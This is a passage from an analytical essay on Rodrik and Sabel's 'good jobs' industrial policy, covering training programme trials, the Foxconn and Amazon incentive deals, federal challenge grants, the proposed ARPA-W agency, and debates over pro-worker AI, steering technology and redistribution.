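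Arnold Ventures' *Statement on MDRC Study of CUNY Accelerated Study in Associate Programs (ASAP)* (2026) reports that ASAP now puts more emphasis on career advice and on courses with demonstrated value. The foundation has paid for ASAP's expansion, so it is not neutral, but this is the kind of revision that Rodrik and Sabel recommend. The change also shows that they relied on ASAP too early. In 2019 they had evidence about graduation but none about pay, and Weiss and colleagues describe ASAP as a programme for completing degrees, not for workforce development.

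Other trials support the general approach. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* describes strong results for QUEST and Year Up, which gives disadvantaged young people six months of training followed by a six-month paid internship. *Unpacking the Long-Term Impact of Holistic Supports for Community College Students* (2026) found that a Chicago support programme similar to ASAP was still increasing the number of degrees earned after eight years. But Straight Talk on Evidence notes that some sectoral programmes (which train people for particular local industries) have shown no significant effect. Mark Elliott, an author of the QUEST study, told San Antonio Report that only five or six American organizations had ever demonstrated significant earnings gains in an equally rigorous evaluation.

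### Better workers or better jobs?

All these trials assigned workers or students to a programme, rather than assigning firms to an agreement about the number or quality of their jobs. Employers advise QUEST on skills and hire its graduates if they wish, but the trial did not test any promise by employers about pay, hours or promotion.

This gap is serious because the market failure Rodrik and Sabel describe concerns the jobs firms choose to offer. Suppose a hospital hires a QUEST graduate for a nursing post that it would otherwise have given to someone else. The trial records a gain for the graduate, but the city has no more good jobs than before. If the post would otherwise have stayed empty, the city gains too. The trial cannot distinguish these cases because it did not follow the people who might have been hired instead.

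A partnership between community colleges and Amazon is the closest thing to an employer agreement in this part of the paper. Amazon pays tuition, fits work schedules around classes, and offers a route from unskilled work into management. Rodrik and Sabel cite an interview with the president of Columbus State Community College in Ohio as their source, and give no figures on how many workers were promoted. In 2022, Rodrik used press reports of close monitoring and arbitrary dismissals at Amazon to illustrate bad jobs.

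### Foxconn, Amazon and the price of a job

Rodrik and Sabel cite deals that fix every term in advance as examples of the wrong approach. The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn agreed to create 13,000 jobs in Wisconsin for more than $4.5 billion in incentives, or about $346,000 per job. Amazon promised New York 25,000 jobs over a decade for nearly $3 billion, or just under $120,000 per job. Rodrik and Sabel blame the failure of the Foxconn deal on unforeseen changes in demand and technology, and the failure of the Amazon deal on an unexpected political reaction. They argue that such contracts leave little room to renegotiate when circumstances change.

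Events in Wisconsin only partly support this. The state and Foxconn did renegotiate, signing a new contract in April 2021 for 1,454 jobs and at most $80 million in state tax credits, about $55,000 per job. Because the original credits depended on hiring and investment, the state had avoided paying most of them. Local governments fared worse, since they had already spent heavily on land and roads for the larger project. Microsoft later bought much of the land for data centres. Interim milestones would have helped these local governments most, because they could have prepared the site in stages.

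Amazon cancelled its New York plan in February 2019, before receiving the incentives, and went ahead with a parallel project in Virginia. Revisable job targets would probably not have saved the New York deal, because many opponents objected to subsidizing Amazon at all. Consulting them earlier might have led to a different deal or no deal at all.

Better evidence against these deals comes from Timothy Bartik of the Upjohn Institute, who has compared many local programmes. According to Rodrik and Sabel's summary of his work, by far the most cost-effective strategy is to give small and medium-sized firms customized services, such as training designed for local employers or advice on marketing and technology. Tax incentives cost much more for each job they actually create, and more still when a state pays for them by cutting education or infrastructure. Yet by Bartik's figures, which Rodrik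 cites, American governments spend more than $46 billion a year on business tax incentives and about $1 billion on customized training and business advice. Moving about 2% of the tax incentive money to these services would nearly double their funding.

The cost per job of a subsidy depends on how many jobs it actually creates. Rodrik quotes an estimate by Slattery and Zidar that the average subsidy negotiated with a single firm is $160 million for 1,500 promised jobs, or about $107,000 each. If only a quarter of those jobs depended on the subsidy, each additional job would cost about $427,000.

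Bartik's comparison is a good argument for changing how states spend their money. It gives less support to negotiated agreements, because an agency can tailor a training course to a firm without setting a provisional goal for the quality of the firm's jobs. Services that are cheap per job at $1 billion a year might cost more per job at $10 billion, once they have reached the firms that benefit most. Bartik's 2018 study was about manufacturing, whereas Rodrik expects most new good jobs to come from the service sector.

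### The meta-treatment argument

Reviews of job-creation policies have found few that work reliably everywhere. Austin and colleagues took an agnostic position in response, while David Autor and two co-authors, in another review, called for more randomized trials. Rodrik and Sabel think such pessimism is misplaced. They propose what they call a meta-treatment, a procedure that each place follows to find the policies that suit it. If the right policy differs from place to place, a single policy tested in many places should give mixed results, so they want evaluators to judge the whole system of governance.

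The argument that mixed results from individual programmes do not count against the diagnostic procedure is logically sound. Suppose half of a country's towns lack trained workers and the other half lack roads. A training programme tested in every town would look mediocre, and so would a road programme, but an agency that diagnosed each town correctly would succeed in all of them. However, the results would look the same if both programmes were mediocre everywhere, so they cannot count in favour of the procedure either.

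The argument also makes failure too easy to explain away. Rodrik and Sabel treat the success of QUEST and ASAP as evidence for their principles but attribute disappointing results elsewhere mainly to uniform programmes. If an adaptive programme failed, its defenders could say that it had not adapted well enough. ASAP's success in Ohio is also awkward for them. Advisers there respond to each student's problems, but the colleges imported the overall design from New York, so a fairly standard package can work in a new place.

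For a fair test, researchers would have to specify in advance what result would count against the meta-treatment. The government could randomly divide willing regions into three groups. The first would receive money for a fixed menu of services, the second would receive the same money but could revise its goals and methods, and the third would receive nothing until later. Researchers would then measure the share of all local workers, including those outside the programme, whose jobs met a standard that the regions could not change. If the second group did no better than the first after, say, eight years, that would count against the meta-treatment, even if both did better than the third.

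Such a trial would need many regions. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to policy, changes in the share of good jobs vary between regions with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 20 regions in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be 3 × √(2/20), or about 0.95 points, and researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 2.7 points or more. With 100 regions in each group, they could detect effects of about 1.2 points. That is a large experiment, but a government expanding a national programme in stages could run it at little extra cost by choosing at random which regions went first.

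### Reception and the 2022 plan

The blogger gulzar05 (2020), in *Creating a "good jobs economy"?*, doubted whether governments could carry out the paper's proposals. He liked the idea of management advice for small firms but pointed out that India would need hundreds of affordable advisers who do not yet exist. He also thought that a few months of training could not make up for years of poor schooling, and that poor countries lacked the capable officials and the trust that such partnerships require. QUEST is not evidence against his point about schooling, because it supports people for 23 months on average and admits only those who read and calculate well enough to have a reasonable chance of finishing.

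The paper most clearly influenced Rodrik's own later work. In 2021 he and the economist Stefanie Stantcheva argued for good-jobs policies in a chapter for a commission that President Emmanuel Macron had appointed on France's economic future. His 2022 proposal for the Hamilton Project, a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, adapted the argument to American local government.

Under that plan, local coalitions of officials, firms, colleges, and worker and community groups would compete for grants funded by Congress. Rodrik would have each coalition set a target number of good jobs and a deadline, and appoint a full-time official to run the effort. Firms would receive training, infrastructure or technical help. In return, they would make provisional commitments to create jobs at different skill levels, and might also agree to help local suppliers improve or to delay moving work abroad.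 The only penalty default would be losing that help. A national platform would let regions learn from one another's results.

At the launch, Rodrik called this "quid pro quo" the core of good industrial policy, according to Route Fifty's *The Case for Expanding Industrial Policy to Cover Service Jobs*. Mary Kay Henry, then president of the Service Employees International Union, agreed that service work needed public investment, because private firms would not invest enough to make it pay a living wage. She said workers also needed to be able to organize, though organizing alone would not be enough.

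### The federal challenge grants

Rodrik modelled the competition for funds on two programmes that the Biden administration had created with money from the American Rescue Plan, the pandemic relief law of 2021. The Build Back Better Regional Challenge had $1 billion to develop regional industries, and the Good Jobs Challenge had $500 million for partnerships that train workers for employers with vacancies. Together they received less than 0.1 per cent of the law's $1.9 trillion. Rodrik wrote that the two programmes came closest to the spirit of his proposal but lacked ambition.

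Rodrik did not claim that the paper had inspired them, and a resemblance is weak evidence that it did. Competitive grants and training partnerships are much older than the paper, as QUEST shows. The documented influence is that of the grants on Rodrik's plan. Resemblance is also weak evidence that the paper inspired the partnerships he found in *Our Towns*, a travel book by James and Deborah Fallows. In Greenville, South Carolina, for example, local companies send engineers to teach at a public elementary school. Rodrik acknowledges that the people behind such projects were responding to immediate local problems.

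Route Fifty described the Good Jobs Challenge in 2022 as a successful example of Rodrik's approach, but the government had announced the 32 grants only that August, too recently for anyone to know whether they had worked. The administration expected the grants to place more than 50,000 people in jobs, but a count of placements cannot show how many of those people would have found similar work anyway. The Regional Challenge is easier to evaluate because the government chose 21 winners from 60 finalists. Researchers could compare wages and employment in the winning regions with those in the 39 losing finalists, although the winners may have been stronger to begin with.

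Neither programme had secure funding beyond the relief money. A second round of the Good Jobs Challenge in 2024 offered $25 million, a twentieth of the original sum. In 2025, in its budget request for the following year, the Trump administration asked Congress to abolish the Economic Development Administration, which ran both programmes.

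## From worker-friendly technology to AI

Rodrik argued in 2022 that training workers and advising local firms will achieve little if new technology keeps eliminating the jobs these efforts depend on, so government should also influence which technologies companies develop. "Building a Good Jobs Economy" gives this idea only a few sentences. Rodrik and Sabel name automation, digital technology and the knowledge economy as trends that make good jobs scarcer, but they never mention AI. They expect public agencies to discuss choices of technology with firms, as one question among many. In the closing section, they treat the direction of technological change as central to political economy, and therefore as something a society can debate and choose.

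Rodrik and Sabel propose no separate innovation policy. They use DARPA and ARPA-E as models for managing agreements, not as a way to get different machines invented. This leaves a gap, because an agency can persuade a hospital to pick the better of two existing computer systems, but the hospital cannot pick one that nobody has developed.

### An innovation policy for workers

Rodrik soon began to fill the gap. The Industrial Strategy Council's *An Industrial Strategy for good jobs*, an article based on the paper, urges governments to steer innovation toward green and employment-friendly technologies, and ranks this above speeding up innovation. In slides for a June 2020 talk, *Reshaping Economic Strategy After COVID-19*, Rodrik argued that the direction of technology depends on taxes and research subsidies, the norms of innovators, and who has a say in the workplace. He criticized the common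 assumption that technology develops by itself and workers must retrain to keep up.

In *Fixing capitalism's good jobs problem*, Rodrik and Stantcheva (2021) turned this into a set of policies. When workers lack the skills that new technology demands, a government can educate the workers or redirect innovation toward the skills they already have. Rodrik and Stantcheva think policymakers almost entirely ignore the second option. They would review tax rules that favour machines over workers, build employment into the tax incentives for research, and apply a "prospective employment test" when choosing which innovations to fund.

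They would give the least support to what the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors call "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without being much more productive. Suppose a worker costs a firm $30,000 a year and a machine that does the same job costs $31,000. The firm keeps the worker. If a tax break lowers the firm's cost for the machine to $29,000, the firm replaces the worker. It saves $1,000, while taxpayers lose $2,000.

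Removing such a tax break is the safest of these proposals because it requires no forecast about technology. The employment test is much harder to apply because officials would have to judge an invention before anyone knew how employers would use it. For example, speech recognition can help a doctor write notes or replace the typist who used to type them.

Rodrik and Stantcheva open their argument with Tesla, which announced in 2016 that it would build its Model 3 in a fully automated factory. By mid-2018 the robots were not working as planned, the company was close to financial collapse, and it had to set up a new assembly line staffed by people. Elon Musk conceded that excessive automation had been a mistake. The story is good evidence that executives can put too much faith in a technology. It is weaker evidence for public intervention, since Tesla corrected the error in response to its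 losses, and we can infer little about later robots from the failings of robots in 2018.

### ARPA-W

In his 2022 proposal, Rodrik called for a federal agency to carry out the policy. ARPA-W, with the W standing for workers, would fund early research on technologies that complement people with ordinary skills. He gives several reasons, apart from the tax system, why private innovators neglect such technologies. Venture capitalists prefer investments that pay off quickly, so they may pass over inventions whose benefits come late or go to society at large. Competition from low-wage countries has pushed firms toward saving labour. Venture funding is also concentrated in a few firms and cities, which encourages groupthink about what is worth inventing. A public agency could pay for some of the neglected research, but it would not change the tax system or the balance of power at work.

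ARPA-W would set and revise milestones with its research teams much as ARPA-E does. Rodrik takes further details from DARPA, where programme directors serve terms of three to five years and staff rate each project every quarter as green (on track), yellow (missed a milestone but should recover) or red (missed a critical milestone and may fail). A project with very promising results can get a larger budget.

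Rodrik leaves the agency to develop numerical targets, but he offers an initial checklist. A good project would increase what workers with intermediate skills can do, widen the range of tasks they perform, help them adapt services to individual customers, or raise labour's share of value added (workers' share of the value of a firm's output after it has paid its suppliers). He takes the last criterion from Acemoglu, who argues that automation lowers the labour share while new tasks raise it.

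The labour share is easy to measure but can be misleading. Suppose a firm adds $100 million of value and pays $60 million of it to workers. A new tool then raises the value added to $150 million and pay to $75 million. The workers gain $15 million, but their share falls from 60% to 50%, so the tool would fail the test. The measurement also comes too late, because the agency has to choose projects years before any firm uses the results.

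A director of battery research at ARPA-E can measure the cost of storing electricity in a laboratory, but the effect of an ARPA-W tool on jobs depends on how employers deploy it. Rodrik cites work by Azoulay and co-authors, who find that the ARPA model suits problems with a clear mission, technologies that exist in early form, and markets that work badly for new ideas. He believes ARPA-W meets these conditions. It seems plausible that it meets the second and third, but its mission is less clear than those of the agencies it is modeled on.

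Rodrik does not specify a budget for the agency. If it received $350 million, ARPA-E's 2026 budget, its spending would be too small relative to private investment in AI to redirect the whole industry. It could still matter in fields that investors neglect. Rodrik's examples, which he takes from Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, include software that adapts lessons to each pupil while teachers give more individual support, diagnostic tools that let nurses do work now reserved for physicians, and light robots that work beside people in car factories. He also proposes intermediate bodies that would help local employers adopt the results and report back on which tools had improved jobs. That feedback might be the best answer to the measurement problem, because the agency could learn from workplaces which projects deserved more money.

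### Long-term care

Rodrik discusses elder care at length as an example. The United States has a shortage of people to care for the elderly at home or in assisted living, because the pay is low and the conditions are poor. Home-care aides cannot perform even simple medical tasks such as changing a bandage or giving eye drops, which limits their productivity and therefore what employers can pay them. Following Paul Osterman, Rodrik lists higher legal standards, higher payments from public insurers, and higher productivity as remedies. He considers higher productivity the most reliable. Workers would receive more training and discretion, along with digital tools that collect information about a resident in real time and help aides respond.

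Suppose an aide earns $16 an hour and spends ten hours a week with a client. A nurse also visits once a week to change a dressing, which costs $80. With a tablet that sends the nurse a picture of the wound, the aide could change the dressing. If the tablet and the nurse's remote check cost $20 a week, the saving is $60, enough to raise the aide's pay by $6 an hour. Rodrik also expects better-run care to reduce staff turnover and hospital admissions, which could save much more.

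However, the saving goes to whoever paid for the nurse or the hospital, often a public insurer, while the care agency pays the aide. Unless the insurer shares the money, the agency has no reason to buy the tablet or raise the aide's wage. Changing a bandage also doesn't require AI. If the obstacle is a rule about who may do it, a better tool might lead regulators to relax the rule, but they would still have to make that decision. The example therefore supports Rodrik's broader strategy, in which agencies change several things together, more than it supports ARPA-W alone.

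### Rodrik on AI

AI was one of several technologies in Rodrik's 2022 proposal, and has since become a subject of its own. In *What Even Is a 'Good' Job?* (New York Times, November 2025), he called the idea that nobody can control AI a myth, and asked for a national programme to improve technology for service work.

In March 2026, Rodrik (2026) explained why the market might lead firms to choose the wrong technology. Digital platforms and automated warehouses have raised productivity, but most of the gain has gone to companies such as Uber and Amazon. Drawing on Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, he argued that firms may prefer systems that divide work into small tasks and control workers tightly, although the same technology could give workers more autonomy and responsibility. This adds to the case against so-so automation, because a warehouse can turn good jobs into bad ones without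 cutting any workers. Policymakers who only counted jobs would miss that harm.

A month later, in *To work for us, AI must not think for us*, Rodrik was more hopeful about who could benefit. He thinks AI differs from earlier automation because it can help people with the least skill and education most. A junior customer-service agent can draw on the experience of senior colleagues, and a craftsman can offer more technically demanding services. He also reports that AI can find data, analyse them and write up the results in under half an hour, a job that would take a research assistant several days. This makes him more efficient, as he says, but it looks a lot like automation for the research assistant, so whether a technology complements or replaces labour can depend on whose labour it is.

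In the column, Rodrik warns mainly that displacing human thought is a greater danger than losing jobs. He still chooses his own research questions, but he notices that AI tools already suggest new ones and influence how he understands other people's work. He calls for new regulation and for professional norms, such as disclosure of how researchers used AI and promotion decisions that favour work done by human minds. The later columns listed on his *Commentary* page, up to July 2026, are about other subjects, including manufacturing and American trade policy.

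### The knowledge externality

Rodrik bases the warning on a model by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. When people work out how to solve their own problems, they also add to the general knowledge that helps others solve theirs. AI that gives good advice about a particular problem lets them skip the effort. Each person weighs the effort only against the private benefit and ignores what others would have learned.

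Suppose that solving a problem yourself takes effort worth $50, and what you learn is later worth $1 to each of 100 other people. If AI gives you an equally good answer for free, you save $50 and the others lose $100 in total. Everyone who faces this choice uses AI, so general knowledge shrinks. In the extreme case it disappears, and the AI systems that draw on it get worse too. Rodrik stresses that this is only a theoretical possibility, and that other assumptions lead to better outcomes. For instance, the loss would be smaller if AI added to general knowledge as well as drawing on it.

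As with the good-jobs externality, a sensible private decision leaves out a benefit to others. But the two problems can pull policy in opposite directions. A tool that tells a nurse's aide exactly what to do would score well on Rodrik's 2022 checklist, because it lets a less skilled worker do a more skilled task. Yet if the aide never learns why the advice is right, she gains little expertise to carry into a better job, and fewer experienced people remain to notice when the tool is wrong. Rodrik and Sabel's definition of a good job includes a career path, so ARPA-W would also need to measure whether workers know more after a year of using the tool than they did before.

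### Can policy pick pro-worker technology?

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson made the fullest case for steering AI in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (February 2026). They define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker*, 2026). In their view, only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker. A tool that speeds up existing work may let a firm manage with fewer people, and one that lets novices do experts' work may lower the experts' pay. This standard is stricter than Rodrik's, because in his checklist he welcomes tools that help people with ordinary skills take over tasks from specialists.

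The economist Joshua Gans doubts that pro-worker AI is a coherent concept. In *WTF is pro worker AI*, he shares the three economists' wish for technology that raises welfare and spreads income more equally, but does not think they have explained what pro-worker AI is. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sets out his objection. Skills are valuable partly because they are scarce, so a technology that spreads them helps many workers but reduces the advantage of those who already had them. Universal schooling did this to the literate minority, so by the proposal's logic even education would have mixed effects.

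That criticism of the definition is fair, but it is less damaging to Rodrik's version. In a hypothetical town, 10 specialists earn $100,000 each and 90 aides earn $30,000 each. A new tool lets the aides do some of the specialists' work, which raises the aides' pay to $36,000 and lowers the specialists' pay to $80,000. The specialists' expertise is now less valuable, but total pay has risen from $3.7 million to $4.04 million. If a good job is one that pays at least $35,000, the town now has 100 good jobs instead of 10. Someone who wants more good jobs can openly accept such a loss for specialists, as supporters of universal schooling did.

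Gans also asks what market failure would justify government intervention. Rodrik would point to the good-jobs externality and, as a second distortion, the tax bias toward machines. These are reasons to act, but an official couldn't use them to choose which project to fund. AEI adds that cash machines seemed likely to eliminate bank tellers but made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. A test based on predicted employment effects might well have rejected the cash machine. This is a strong argument against withholding support from whatever looks like automation, but a weaker one against ARPA-W, which would add to the range of available technologies without stopping banks from buying any machine they liked.

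Gans and Acemoglu returned to the question of control in October 2026, mainly in connection with AI safety. Acemoglu wants to confine AI to safe uses. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, replied that this would discourage experiments and leave them to a few people, and that society can learn to manage problems as they arise. Acemoglu also argued that if AI will shape a democratic society's future, democratic institutions should decide its direction. Gans accepts part of the premise, noting that people always choose an AI system's objectives and that the choices of people in AI laboratories affect everyone else. So people already choose AI's direction, but officials wouldn't necessarily choose a better one. An agency that funds many competing projects and drops the failures would address Gans's worry about experiments more easily than one that limits how AI is used.

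### If AI can do most tasks

All these proposals assume that human labour will remain valuable enough to support good jobs. Rodrik calls high labour productivity indispensable to a good job, since bargaining only divides the surplus a firm already produces. If AI could do most tasks better and more cheaply than people, an agency would struggle to find technologies that make ordinary workers more productive than the machines.

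Acemoglu thinks that point is distant. In a July 2026 essay, which appears in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he predicts that AI will be able to fully replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years. He argues that firms need time to reorganize and that AI is not yet reliable or general enough to automate whole jobs. The first reason is stronger than the second, because AI is improving quickly. Rodrik writes that current tools do things he never expected to see in his lifetime. Even if AI fully replaces few jobs, it could still have a large effect on employment.

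Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, draws a similar distinction, arguing that AI is poised to take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves. People can still lose work even if AI cannot do any whole job. If AI takes over 60% of the hours in every job in an industry, each worker can produce 2.5 times as much, so employers will need the same number of workers only if customers buy 2.5 times as much.

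Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2026) analyse how the case for steering technology changes as labour loses value. Steering usually sacrifices some output to raise wages, while redistribution loses some of the money because taxes discourage useful activity. When technology first pushes wages down, each extra dollar matters more to workers, so steering becomes more worthwhile. Once wages make up so little of total income that raising them by a few per cent gives workers almost nothing, it is better to maximise output and share the proceeds.

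As total wages fall, the advantage eventually shifts from steering to redistribution. Suppose steering reduces output by 1 unit and raises wages by 5%, while redistribution wastes half of what it collects. When wages total 60, steering gives workers 3 and takes 4 from everyone else, whereas redistribution would have to take 6 to give workers the same 3. When wages total only 10, steering gives workers 0.5 and takes 1.5 from everyone else, but redistribution could provide that 0.5 by taking 1. The two methods take the same amount when wages total 20. If redistribution wasted only a quarter of the money, they would take the same amount when wages total 60, so a country with an efficient welfare state should give up on steering much earlier.

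Rodrik has a reason to continue longer than this calculation suggests. In *Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World*, a presentation with the same title as his 2025 book, Rodrik (2025) argues that losing a job reduces life satisfaction as much as losing several times the income, and that cash transfers cannot make up for it. If he is right, the example undercounts the benefit of steering, because it values a job only by its wage. But researchers measured that loss in societies where most adults work and being without a job carries a stigma. People might suffer much less from not working if most of their neighbours did not work either, but nobody has yet been able to observe such a society.
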